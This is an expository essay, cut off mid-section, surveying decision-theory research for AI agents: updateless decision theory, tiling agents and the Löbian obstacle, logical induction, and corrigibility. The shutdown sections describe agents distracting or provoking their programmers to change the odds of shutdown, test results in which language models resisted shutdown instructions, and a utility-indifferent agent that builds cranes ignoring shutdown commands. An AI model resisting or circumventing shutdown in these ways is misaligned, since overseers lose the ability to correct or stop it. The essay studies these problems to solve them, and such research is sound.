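Agents that follow CDT or EDT refuse to pay because the coin has already landed. Unlike taking one box in Newcomb's problem, paying is evidence only about what Omega would have done if the coin had landed the other way. But the LessWrong wiki's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that both kinds of agent would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked beforehand. They could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if they refused, which would have made paying the cheaper option. Nesov rules this out by having you learn about the game only after the coin has landed, so you have to decide whether to pay because you would have agreed to, even though you never did.

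One of Nesov's readers suggested a more ordinary case. A lottery has two $100 tickets left, and one of them will win $10,000. You are away, so your neighbour buys one for you, and it loses. Many people would feel they owed him $100. But as other readers replied, you have a friendship to protect and may want him to do you such favours again, so this feeling may not be much of a guide to the case with Omega.

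In a symmetric version, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid after the other result. People who always pay gain $9,900 every time, and people who always refuse gain nothing. But a follower of EDT can pay here and still refuse in Nesov's version, so this argument for paying is less decisive than it seems. Paying after heads is good evidence that you would have paid after tails, and in the symmetric version a prize still depends on this.

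Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that it doesn't count against a decision rule if the rule leads agents to disaster only when they can't bind themselves. By that standard, Nesov's problem is no objection to CDT or EDT. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009), Meacham replied that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and that we should reject it.

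### The updateless rule

According to *Timeline of decision theory*, Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) five months after Nesov's essay. It proposes what people now call updateless decision theory (UDT), the rule that an agent should follow the policy that looked best from an earlier standpoint, whatever it has learned since. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a later version as a formula:

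EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here *f* is a policy that assigns an output to every possible input, *E* is a way the world could go, M(f, E) is the probability of *E* if the agent implements *f*, and U(E) is the value of *E*. The agent finds the policy with the highest EU before it considers any input, then gives the output that policy assigns to the input it receives.

Dai described the world as a program that calls the agent's decision procedure. In his program for the mugging, the agent starts with $100. One branch runs the procedure and subtracts $100 if it outputs "pay". The other runs Omega's prediction of the procedure and adds $10,000 if the predicted output is "pay". Paying leaves the agent with either $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100. The agent keeps both branches in this average even when it knows which one it is in.

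Despite the name, an agent that follows UDT can respond to what it observes. In another of Dai's examples, the agent has to predict the colour of each ball as it comes out of an urn with five red and five white balls. The best policy starts with a probability of ½ for red and moves to 4/9 if the first ball is red, as Bayesian updating requires. UDT gives different results from updating only when the agent's choice in one situation affects what happens in another.

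In Dai's original version, the agent chose the output for each input separately, which turned out to be a mistake. Suppose two copies of an agent wake up in a red room and a blue room, and win a prize only if one presses "left" and the other "right". If each copy considers only its own room, it has no reason to prefer either button. In the later version, UDT1.1, the agent chooses the whole policy at once, so both copies can settle on "left in the red room, right in the blue room".

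UDT attracted people because one short rule seemed to solve many problems. In *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012), Dai names Newcomb's problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma, uncertainty about mathematics, how to make an agent like AIXI care about the external world rather than only its inputs, and how to make decisions if every possible world exists. The Alignment Forum's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* presents it as a way to treat the agent as part of the world, whereas a CDT agent acts as though its decision had no causes. UDT also seemed reflectively stable, because an agent that already keeps the commitments it would have made doesn't need to rewrite itself to make them.

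Dai has since become less confident. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he describes a population where most agents follow UDT, a few follow CDT, and nobody can tell which are which. They meet in random pairs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. If the UDT agents cooperate, they get 2 from each other under the payoffs used earlier, while a CDT agent gets 3 from any of them by defecting, and so has no reason to switch to UDT. A commenter answered that this isn't a special problem for UDT, because you always gain when others wrongly believe that your choices are linked to theirs.

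### Commitments older than the agent

UDT doesn't specify how early the "earlier standpoint" should be. Wyeth spent a week talking to many updateless decision theorists and found that they disagreed. In the strongest version, the standpoint is as early as possible, even before the agent existed, because someone may have studied the agent's design before deciding whether to build it. Suppose an investor will build a trading program only if she predicts that it will hand over half its profits. Once the program exists, it gains nothing by handing over the money, but she builds only programs that would do so.

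In a comment under his 2009 essay, Dai considered a simple rule with this effect: "do what my creator would want me to do". The agent asks what its creator would have written, given enough time, in a giant table with the best output for every input. An agent following this rule pays in the mugging, since its creator would have wanted it to.

A standpoint from before an agent existed includes none of its observations and, in the extreme case, nothing about the universe. Dai suggested that a general theory should by default cover all mathematical structures, in case they all exist physically, as the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe this. He adds that people formed the concept of an agent by observing agents in the actual world, so it isn't clear what it would mean to work out the best agent while knowing nothing about the world. He also expects agents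 that care only about our universe to outcompete those that care about all universes.

In a more modest version, the agent follows the commitments it would have made shortly after its creation, when it knew some basic facts about its universe. The agent could make those commitments at that point, except that it can't think through every possible commitment at once. Wyeth therefore suspects that UDT is really about limited computing power, even though McAllister's formula requires the agent to evaluate every policy.

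### When the coin is a digit of pi

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) extends the problem to agents with limited computing power by replacing the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi. Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even, and would have given you $10,000 if it had been odd. If you haven't worked out the digit, you will probably think odd and even are equally likely, so a policy of paying looks worth $4,950, as it did with the coin. Once you have worked it out, you know that the digit is even and that it couldn't have been odd.

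*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) explains why consistency seems to require you to pay anyway. An AI that can't calculate a digit writes a program that can, and has to decide whether the program should pay if asked. This is equivalent to deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI takes the bet, so it writes a program that pays, even if the digit is as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) suggests that the program should inherit a "logical prior" from its weaker creator. It would then pay Omega, but would still calculate the digit if offered an ordinary bet.

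A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objected that this version of the mugging isn't well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega has to predict what you would have done after checking it and finding it even, and a correct check can't give that result.

The answer depends on what Omega does. Suppose it runs a simulation of you that can check the true digit, and your policy is to pay unless you have found the digit to be even. If the digit is odd, the simulation discovers this and pays, and you get $10,000. If the digit is even, you discover this and keep your $100. You do well in both cases by using what you have calculated. But if Omega tampers with the simulation's arithmetic so that the digit always appears to be even, the same policy never earns anything, and paying would have been better by your original probabilities.

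### Why the agent may never use what it learns

So far we have assumed that the agent's prior matches the story, in which the coin is fair and Omega is honest. Demski points out that this is a large assumption. A real agent has to learn such things, so it needs a broad prior, which will give some weight to very strange worlds.

One of Nesov's readers imagined another being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If *p* is the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, a policy of paying is worth (1 − *p*) × 4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth *p* × 10,000. Refusing is better if *p* is above about 33 percent. A UDT agent that started with *p* at one half will therefore refuse Omega, even though by then it knows that No-mega isn't coming.

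Demski's example is Lizard World, where lizards reward agents for refusing Omega on Earth. Suppose an agent starts with a 1 percent probability of ending up there, and the reward is $1 million. Refusing is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000, and paying is worth 0.99 × 4,950, or about $4,900. The agent then finds itself on Earth. An ordinary Bayesian agent would now ignore Lizard World, but a UDT agent keeps giving it a 1 percent weight. The UDT agent therefore refuses Omega, and so fails at the problem UDT was meant to solve. If the lizards instead rewarded agents for never seeing a doctor on Earth, the same reasoning would keep the agent from getting treatment when it was ill.

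This is worse than a dogmatic prior, which stops an agent from trying the actions that would show it was wrong. Here the agent gets the evidence without having to look for it, and still doesn't act on it. If the agent also keeps its earlier mathematical beliefs, it could prove that Lizard World is logically impossible and still obey the lizards. Wyeth thinks people can easily miss this danger when they compare abstract policies, but are much more likely to notice it when they imagine building a robot that works this way.

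Some readers thought Demski was being unfair to UDT, since even an ordinary Bayesian might believe that a god will reward people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski accepted this, but replied that UDT has this problem plus another that is harder to fix. Another reader suggested that for every world that rewards an action there may be one that punishes it. Demski admitted that he had overstated how often the problem would arise, but doubts that everything cancels out.

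The failure also requires a link between worlds. Suppose an agent thinks rainbows and puppies are equally likely to be the valuable thing to produce, and it will find out which before it acts. Rainbows would be worth 100 and puppies 90. The table gives the expected value of three policies. In the last column, whichever is valuable in the real world is also valuable in the world that turns out not to be real.

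| Policy | Only the agent's own world counts | Both possible worlds count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Produce whichever turns out to be valuable | 95 | 95 |
| Always produce rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always produce puppies | 45 | 90 |

An agent that follows UDT uses what it finds out if there is no link, but with the link it produces rainbows even after learning that only puppies are valuable. Demski calls hypotheses of this kind "nosy neighbours" and thinks they are hard to exclude from a broad prior.

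### Revising the prior

Demski's response is open-minded updatelessness, in which an agent doesn't update on everything but can revise its prior. He imagines people who know how to build an AI system that follows UDT, but aren't sure which of two priors represents their own beliefs. Judged by one of these priors, a system that gave both equal weight for ever would cause a catastrophe. If the system could find out which prior was right, they would want it to switch to it. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior to endorse. In an earlier formulation, an agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities or when it reflects on how to choose priors.

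He also considers a simpler condition, "eventual learning", in which the standpoint moves forward but may lag behind. For example, an agent in week 100 might act on the policy that looked best in week 50. Suppose Omega tosses a coin in week 3, it lands tails, and Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of that toss. An agent that never moves its standpoint pays for ever. The lagging agent stops in week 6, when its standpoint reaches the toss. But if Omega tosses a new coin each week, the standpoint is always earlier than the latest toss, so the lagging agent keeps paying and benefits whenever a coin lands heads.

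This compromise seems sensible, but it gives up some consistency. Before the toss in week 3, the agent would have preferred to remove the lag, because Omega would then have paid it every week after heads. One of Demski's readers argued that no general rule can separate safe updates from harmful ones, since someone could always punish exactly the update the rule allows. Demski is willing to assume such cases away as long as the resulting theory still handles them fairly sanely. He doesn't claim that eventual learning is a true requirement of rationality.

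Another reader proposed being updateless about physical facts but learning normally about mathematics. Such an agent would pay when Omega tosses a coin, but not when Omega uses a digit of pi that the agent has already calculated. It could still obey the lizards if their world was physically possible.

Wyeth reports that Scott Garrabrant compares the problem to alignment between an agent's past and present selves. The past self is like someone designing a powerful AI system, because it knows less than the present self but wants its own aims to count. The past self wouldn't want the present self to ignore new knowledge or to use that knowledge against the past self. Garrabrant has also suggested that an agent's policy could be a bargain between the possible versions of itself.

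Demski gives a toy example. You have $500, and Omega will ask for $100 up to five times because of one coin that landed tails. If it had landed heads, you would have received $10,000 for each time you would have paid. A standard bargaining rule maximises the product of what the two versions of you end up with:

| Times you pay | Money after tails | Money after heads | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
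| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 400 | 10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 300 | 20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 200 | 30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 50,500 | 0 |

So you should pay twice and then stop, assuming that both versions would have nothing if they failed to agree. If each could keep its $500, the version that sees tails could only lose by paying, so it would never agree. Demski says the bargain would have to be part of a larger one from which every version gains something, but nobody has worked out what that larger bargain would be.

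### Son of EDT

Wyeth proposes a more conventional answer, in which the agent uses EDT to choose a policy, given everything it currently knows, and binds itself to that policy. People on LessWrong call the result Son of EDT, meaning the agent that an EDT agent would turn itself into. It is roughly the version of EDT that Everitt and colleagues describe in which an agent treats its entire future policy as evidence.

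Such an agent commits to paying if it hears about Omega before the toss, but refuses if Omega arrives unannounced after the coin has landed. Wyeth thinks it is reasonable to ask an agent to do well only on the problems it could anticipate. An agent that first considers such commitments after learning that it lives on Earth will also ignore the lizards. Since it uses the mathematics it has already done, it won't commit to paying for a digit that it knows to be even.

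EDT runs into trouble if the agent can modify itself as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing. It might then give Lizard World a probability of 1 percent and permanently bind itself to refuse Omega. It would be no better off than the agent that follows UDT. Wyeth hopes that an agent would have to do a lot of mathematics before it concluded that it should modify itself, and would know more by then. He also thinks designers shouldn't let a new agent modify itself unless they can undo the changes and restart it. He doesn't count the risk as a fault in EDT, because letting a new agent modify itself irreversibly would be dangerous under any decision theory. His advice to designers is sensible, but it means that EDT works only if someone protects a new agent from its own early decisions.

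Son of EDT's choices also can't be predicted by a formula that takes only the prior and the total evidence, because they depend on the order in which the agent learns things. Suppose two agents start with the same prior and eventually learn the same facts, but one hears about Omega before the toss and the other after it. The first pays and the second refuses. Wyeth himself calls the scheme "highly heuristic and ramshackle".

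He still doubts that anyone can find a better theory. He argues that when people discuss which agent would be best, they use everything they know about this universe to choose a policy, as a follower of EDT does when it decides what to become. If they reason as Bayesians, they will probably arrive at something like Son of EDT. This is why the case made him doubt that there is a useful unified theory. He thinks there may still be a unified rule for evaluating policies, but not a unified set of commitments that agents end up with.

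Wyeth's conclusion depends on nobody finding a good repair for UDT. He says there may be a prior that makes nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is smart enough to judge them, and that he would love to see one. In his 2023 essay, Dai wrote that he wasn't sure UDT was even on the right track. A commenter who works on infra-Bayesianism disagreed, arguing that none of the old attempts to formalise UDT is correct but that later progress has largely justified the intuition behind it.

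## How to analyse an agent's trust in its successors

An agent that binds itself to a policy or rewrites its own code hands control to its later self, and an agent that builds another to work for it hands control to that new agent. In each case, the agent has to decide whether to rely on a successor whose individual decisions it can't foresee. *Embedded Agency* points out that the first agent has the power to choose exactly which successor to build, but the successor may be far more intelligent and could use its intelligence against the first agent.

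The first agent needs general reasons to think that whatever the successor decides will be good, because it can't predict the successor's choices one by one. Anyone who could foresee every move of a stronger chess player would already play as well as she does. Researchers call the problem of justifying this trust Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

### Agents that act only on proofs

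Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff published a formal version of the problem in 2013. Their abstract, in the announcement *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. Such agents "tile" because the same design repeats from one generation to the next.

In a simplified version, a program called A runs a power station. It takes an action only if it has proved, from a fixed set of axioms T, that the action is safe. A is considering whether to hand over to B, a faster program with the same axioms and the same rule. Pick any action that B might take, and let C be the claim "if B takes this action, the station stays safe". Write □C for "there is a proof of C from T". A would like to reason as follows:

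1. If B takes the action, then □C, because B acts only on proofs.
2. If □C, then C.
3. So if B takes the action, the station stays safe.

A can establish step 1 by reading B's code. Step 2 seems harmless, since A already acts on every proof it finds. But acting on a proof once you have it is different from proving in advance that any such proof would be right. Löb's theorem, which led an agent to take $5 instead of $10 in an earlier example, rules out the advance proof in almost every case. With ⊢ for "proves", the theorem is:

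If T ⊢ □C → C, then T ⊢ C

So A can prove step 2 only if it can already prove C. A would have to check every action B might take, which would leave it little need for B.

Trusting everything T proves would be worse. Suppose A could prove □C → C for every claim C, including "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that 0 = 1. T can prove anything from a contradiction, so A would find a proof that every action is safe, including blowing up the station. A consistent agent therefore can't prove that everything its own axioms prove is true, a limit people call the Löbian obstacle.

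To prove the theorem, assume T ⊢ □C → C. We can construct a sentence L that is provably equivalent to "if L has a proof, then C".

1. Suppose L has a proof. Then "if L has a proof, then C" has one too. T can also check the proof of L, so "L has a proof" is itself provable. Together these give a proof of C. T can follow this reasoning, so T ⊢ □L → □C.
2. By the assumption, a proof of C implies C, so T ⊢ □L → C.
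3. But □L → C is equivalent to L, so T ⊢ L.
4. T can verify that it has proved L, so T ⊢ □L. By line 2, T ⊢ C.

The obstacle is that A can't approve B, even though B follows the same rule as A with the same axioms. A commenter in *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification* suggested requiring a safety proof with every modification, and didn't find it very restrictive to rule out modifications that are safe but not provably safe. Someone replied that MIRI's work had started from this obvious strategy, and that losing those modifications wasn't the difficulty.

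### Ways round the obstacle

A could approve B if B used weaker axioms. Let T₀ be the ordinary axioms of arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus, for every claim C, the axiom "if T₀ proves C, then C". T₂ adds the same kind of axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁ can carry out step 2 for a successor that uses T₀, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply because the two systems are different.

But each handover lowers the level by one, so an agent that starts at Tₙ can approve a chain of only *n* successors. If it starts at T₃₆₅ and rewrites itself once a day, it reaches T₀ after a year and can't approve another successor. Combining all the systems into one doesn't help, because the first successor would have to use some particular Tₙ, and the levels would run out from there. Each successor can also prove less than the one before, even though it is supposed to be more capable.

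Researchers in and around MIRI found ways for each agent in the chain to approve its successor. One uses an infinite list of systems S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on. Each Sₙ contains the axioms of arithmetic and the rule that whatever Sₙ₊₁ proves is true, unless a number up to *n* encodes a proof of a contradiction in set theory. For any particular *n*, an agent using Sₙ can check all the numbers up to *n*. If set theory is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the agent will find no such proof and can approve a successor that uses Sₙ₊₁.

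This escapes Löb's theorem because no agent on the list can prove that the list goes on forever. For all an agent can prove, a contradiction might turn up at some enormous number, which would make the list an ordinary finite chain. One drawback is that A's trust in B now depends on a fact about set theory that has nothing to do with power stations. Another is that each successor can still prove a little less than its predecessor.

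Another construction, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same system. The axioms mention a number κ (kappa) without specifying it, and an agent acts only if it can prove that the station will stay safe for κ steps. If B proves that its action is safe for κ steps, A may conclude only that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. A's own step brings the total back to κ. The guarantee covers any fixed number of steps but not an unlimited future, so it doesn't suit a goal with no end date.

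Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought their technical methods showed that agents could avoid the obstacle, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. That seems right, because an agent has good reason to trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does, and neither a countdown nor a condition about set theory captures that reason.

### Trusting your future beliefs

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities. An agent can be 99 percent sure that its axioms are consistent without having to believe that 0 = 1. But ordinary probability theory can't be used here, because it requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows from what it knows. If a distant digit of pi is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 =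 2.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced this requirement with the betting market in mathematical claims described earlier. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the agent's probability for the claim. Each day, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proven claims. Traders see the prices and place orders, but the time they take to work out a strategy can grow only polynomially with the number of days. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices from which no such trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

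For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes years to run. Shares in the three outputs cost 40, 35 and 30 cents. A trader who sells one of each collects $1.05 and will eventually owe exactly $1, so it makes 5 cents whatever the output is. If the agent kept making this mistake on similar programs, the trader's profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to make the three prices add up to about $1, long before it can run the programs.

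*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) summarises the main theorem, which is that for any such theorem prover, some computable sequence of beliefs meets this standard. The algorithm simulates the traders and looks for prices at which they can't profit. Such prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly. For example, the claim "on day 100, this claim will cost less than 50 cents" is true if its price that day is below 50 cents, so traders should buy, and false otherwise, so they should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require traders to adjust their orders gradually as prices change, so that anyone who buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between. Given one such claim for each day, the inductor's prices approach 50 cents so closely that no trader can tell which side they will fall on.

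The inductor also comes to trust its future beliefs. Its price for a claim today approaches the price it expects later, because a trader could otherwise profit from the predictable change. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved a stronger property, which they summarise roughly as

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

Here φ is a claim, P_later is the probability the inductor will give φ in the future, and E_now is the inductor's current expectation. Suppose the inductor now gives a conjecture a probability of 10 percent. Its current probability for the conjecture, conditional on later putting it above 95 percent, is still at least about 95 percent. So the inductor expects later changes in its probabilities to be justified.

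This is a probabilistic counterpart of step 2. It avoids contradiction partly because it is approximate and holds only after enough learning, and partly because the cut-off at *p* is slightly blurred. With a sharp cut-off it would be false. Let φ be the claim "my later probability for φ will be below 50 percent". If the later probability is exactly 50 percent, φ is false, so the inductor's current self should give φ a probability near zero in that case and not defer to its later self. With a blurred cut-off, the inductor trusts its later self in general but can still disagree with it about paradoxical claims like φ.

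A logical inductor also handles the consistency of its axioms sensibly. It learns to expect that any particular search for a contradiction in arithmetic will fail, but it never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent.

All these results are about beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their algorithm doesn't make decisions, even about what to think about next. It also uses its resources inefficiently, and its guarantees apply in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. Even perfect trust in its future beliefs wouldn't be enough for an agent to hand over its decisions. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, the man who buys boxes pays on Monday to stop himself from buying one on Tuesday because he expects to use his beliefs badly, even though he doesn't expect to learn anything false by then.

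### Trusting your future decisions

Demski and colleagues therefore define trust in terms of decisions. One agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. What counts as trust depends on which modifications are available. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them trusts its later selves, even when it could remove those properties. The definition also covers a person deciding whether to rely on an AI system, and an AI system deciding whether to let people change it.

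They studied updateless decision theory (UDT) because it evaluates all of an agent's decisions using the same prior. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent's earlier self can have a reason to restrict its later self's choices, as in counterfactual mugging. They give four theorems for UDT, which they call "mathematical sketches".

The simplest argument is for UDT1.1, the version of updateless decision theory that chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes a fair world, where an agent's results depend only on how it behaves. For any policy that includes rewriting itself, there is another that looks the same from outside, in which the agent only pretends to rewrite itself and then behaves as the rewritten agent would have done. Both policies are worth the same in a fair world, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The argument is correct but isn't very informative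 about trust, because the agent settles everything in one calculation and its earlier self never has to rely on a later decision that it can't foresee.

The original UDT chooses each response separately, so there are real decisions to trust, but the agent may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will press red with probability *r*, green is worth 10(1 − *r*) and red is worth 5*r*. It presses red whenever *r* is above two thirds, though it would be better off rewriting itself to press green. Demski and colleagues show that the agent has no reason to rewrite itself if such problems never arise, but they admit that their result depends almost entirely on this assumption.

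Their main theorem comes closer to what Vingean reflection requires. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one observation, and can't force further modifications. The argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent could rewrite itself now so that it makes a certain choice later. In a fair world, this is worth the same as pretending to rewrite itself and then making that choice anyway.
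2. This is worth no more than the best combination of something to do now, without rewriting, and something to do later.
3. The agent knows that its later self will choose whatever looks best by the same rule, and it believes that this will work out at least as well as the best combination.
4. So it has nothing to gain by rewriting itself.

The agent doesn't need to know what its later self will choose, only how it will choose. But step 3 relies on a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The agent must also form expectations about its own expectations, and the theorem doesn't include a method for doing this with limited computing power. (The fourth theorem is an earlier variation on this one, with slightly different assumptions.)

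A tiling theorem also doesn't show that an agent is worth preserving. An updateless agent that obeys the lizards in Demski's earlier example judges all its decisions by the same bad prior, so it sees no reason to change them.

### What remains a conjecture

Demski and colleagues hope to replace the idealised agent with one that reasons like a logical inductor. This would make the bad prior a more serious problem, because a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. An updateless agent would keep using those beliefs to judge its commitments long after it had formed better ones.

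They illustrate what they want with a variation on counterfactual mugging. Omega uses a biased coin, with every bias equally likely, and first shows you some practice tosses. If the real toss lands heads, it asks you for $10. If it lands tails, it gives you $100, provided you would have paid after heads. When the probability of heads is *h*, paying is worth

100(1 − h) − 10h

which is positive as long as *h* is below 10/11. If the practice tosses suggest that *h* is 0.95, paying is worth −$4.50. UDT then recommends refusing if Omega considers only what you would do after seeing those particular tosses. If your chance of the $100 instead depends on how often you would pay across all the practice tosses you might have seen, UDT recommends paying regardless of what you saw. So the agent uses the evidence exactly when Omega does. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat what it learns by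 thinking in the same way, and to use it unless there is a good reason not to.

It isn't obvious how to define this, since an agent that changes its mind by thinking hasn't observed anything new. Demski and colleagues propose to treat the agent's full list of beliefs as its observation. But a sentence that describes the whole list is much longer than any sentence a logical inductor has yet assigned a probability. Sam Eisenstat's proposed modification, Bayesian Logical Induction, extends the inductor's beliefs to these longer sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and some further consistency conditions would be enough for a good tiling theorem. Earlier work by Demski and Martín Soto produced a version of UDT for logical inductors, but it wasn't very good and didn't lead to a tiling theorem.

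In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Demski reports a limited tiling result, due to "Sam", for a decision theory based on logical induction. He doesn't think reflective oracles are the answer, because they let an agent look ahead to the output of any computation, including its successor's. He also hopes Payor's Lemma can replace Löb's theorem in explaining how agents that reason about one another could cooperate. The lemma is that if T ⊢ □(□C → C) → C, then T ⊢ C. Its proof doesn't need a self-referring sentence like L, which is one reason to hope it will carry over to probabilities.

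Few people are working on any of this. Demski wrote that he knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and still did. He also thought the results were far from yielding practical advice that wasn't obvious.

### Does the obstacle matter for real systems?

An obvious objection is that real AI systems don't act on proofs. In the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a defender of the work granted that its link to building safe AI was "neither obvious nor certain", and that people able to build such systems might solve the problem as a side effect of something else. The defender argued that clearly stated difficulties are rare, and that you learn more from a problem when you can check whether your proof works. This justifies studying the obstacle, but it doesn't show that real systems will face it.

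Demski himself has lost interest in agents that must prove every action safe. He thinks maximising expected value is a better model of agents and would rather prove that certain safety properties of a whole system tile.

Still, using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't remove all of the difficulty. An agent that can describe its own reasoning can also describe claims that are true only if it doubts them. Such claims will mislead the agent if it infers that a claim is true merely because it will later believe the claim. Garrabrant and colleagues had to replace the sharp cut-off in their theorem with a gradual one for this reason. Any general account of self-trust has to explain when an agent should make this inference, whether or not the agent uses proofs.

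None of this implies that a trained neural network would get stuck as A does. People usually trust their later selves without any general principle, and engineers can test a new system before they rely on it. The case for demanding more than tests is strongest for long chains of successors. If each rewrite has an independent one in a million chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the risk of corruption is about 0.1 percent over a thousand rewrites and about 63 percent over a million. No realistic amount of testing could show that the risk per rewrite was much lower than one in a million.

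A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* suggested avoiding the problem by assuming that part of the learning algorithm never changes. The agent could then become very capable without having to approve changes to that part. Demski replied that an algorithm nobody understands might include other agents with their own views about self-improvement. The commenter thought that good enough guarantees about the system would also keep those agents contained, but doubted that people could work out within two decades how to train such a system.

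## How to analyse an agent that accepts correction and shutdown

Testing a new AI system is useful only if people can still change it or switch it off when a test goes badly. But an agent with almost any goal can usually achieve more of it by staying on, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it is switched off.

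Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. It must let them change it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. To make the problem precise, they studied an agent with a shutdown button and looked for a utility function that meets five conditions:

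1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The third condition matters because an agent that wants to shut down might do something harmful to make people press the button.

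In tests, language models have sometimes acted against shutdown instructions, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) is one method for testing this. But researchers disagree about how often agents would resist when it matters most. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that staying on may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals overall. An agent that also cares about what people want may have good reason to stop, especially if carrying on would cause a catastrophe.

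Thorstad also criticises a formal argument by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. They argue that for every such function that favours shutdown in a new situation, you can construct others that favour carrying on, so a patient agent will probably carry on. Thorstad answers that real systems learn general lessons, so a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one either.

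These are fair objections to the claim that resistance is likely. But people most need to correct an agent when its training has gone wrong, so a designer has reason to want an agent that accepts shutdown even if its goals are bad.

Soares and colleagues think it is a mistake to penalise the agent for tampering with its shutdown button or deceiving its programmers, because the agent would still have a reason to look for manipulation that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

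### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI system that people could blow up if it turned against them. This threat might only lead the system to take control of the detonator, but a system indifferent to being blown up would have no reason to do so.

For example, suppose finishing a job is worth 10 to an agent, and there is a 50 percent chance that someone will press the button first. The agent can distract the programmers, which lowers the chance to 10 percent, or provoke them, which raises it to 90 percent. Either would take effort, which reduces the value of the finished job to 9. The table shows the expected utility of each option for three possible rewards for shutting down.

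| Reward for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Distract them | Provoke them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

A reward of 10 gives the right result, but only while the job is worth about 10. If the agent has a stroke of luck and the job becomes worth 100, it will again want to keep people away from the button. Soares and colleagues therefore used a variation on Armstrong's technique, in which the reward adjusts itself. Let U_N be the agent's normal utility function, U_S one that favours safe shutdown, and *a* what the agent does before anyone can press the button. The combined utility function is

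U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if someone does

where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

The first part of the correction term f(a) adds the utility the agent would have expected to get without the shutdown. The second part subtracts the utility it expects to get from U_S. The agent then expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up any utility to make either case more likely. It still shuts down when someone presses the button, because f(a) doesn't depend on what the agent does afterwards.

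Soares and colleagues proved that, until then, the agent behaves exactly like one that pursues U_N and is certain that nobody will press the button. This causes two serious failures.

Suppose the agent is writing software for cranes on a building site. The project is worth 10 if the cranes ignore shutdown commands and 9.99 if they obey them, because the extra code takes time. U_S assigns 0 to a shutdown that also stops the cranes and −1,000 to one that leaves them running. If the cranes ignore commands, the correction term is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so the agent gets −1,000 + 1,010 = 10 when someone presses the button. If they obey, it gets 9.99. The agent therefore builds cranes that ignore shutdown commands. The correction term cancels any penalty in U_S, however large, so the design fails the fourth condition.

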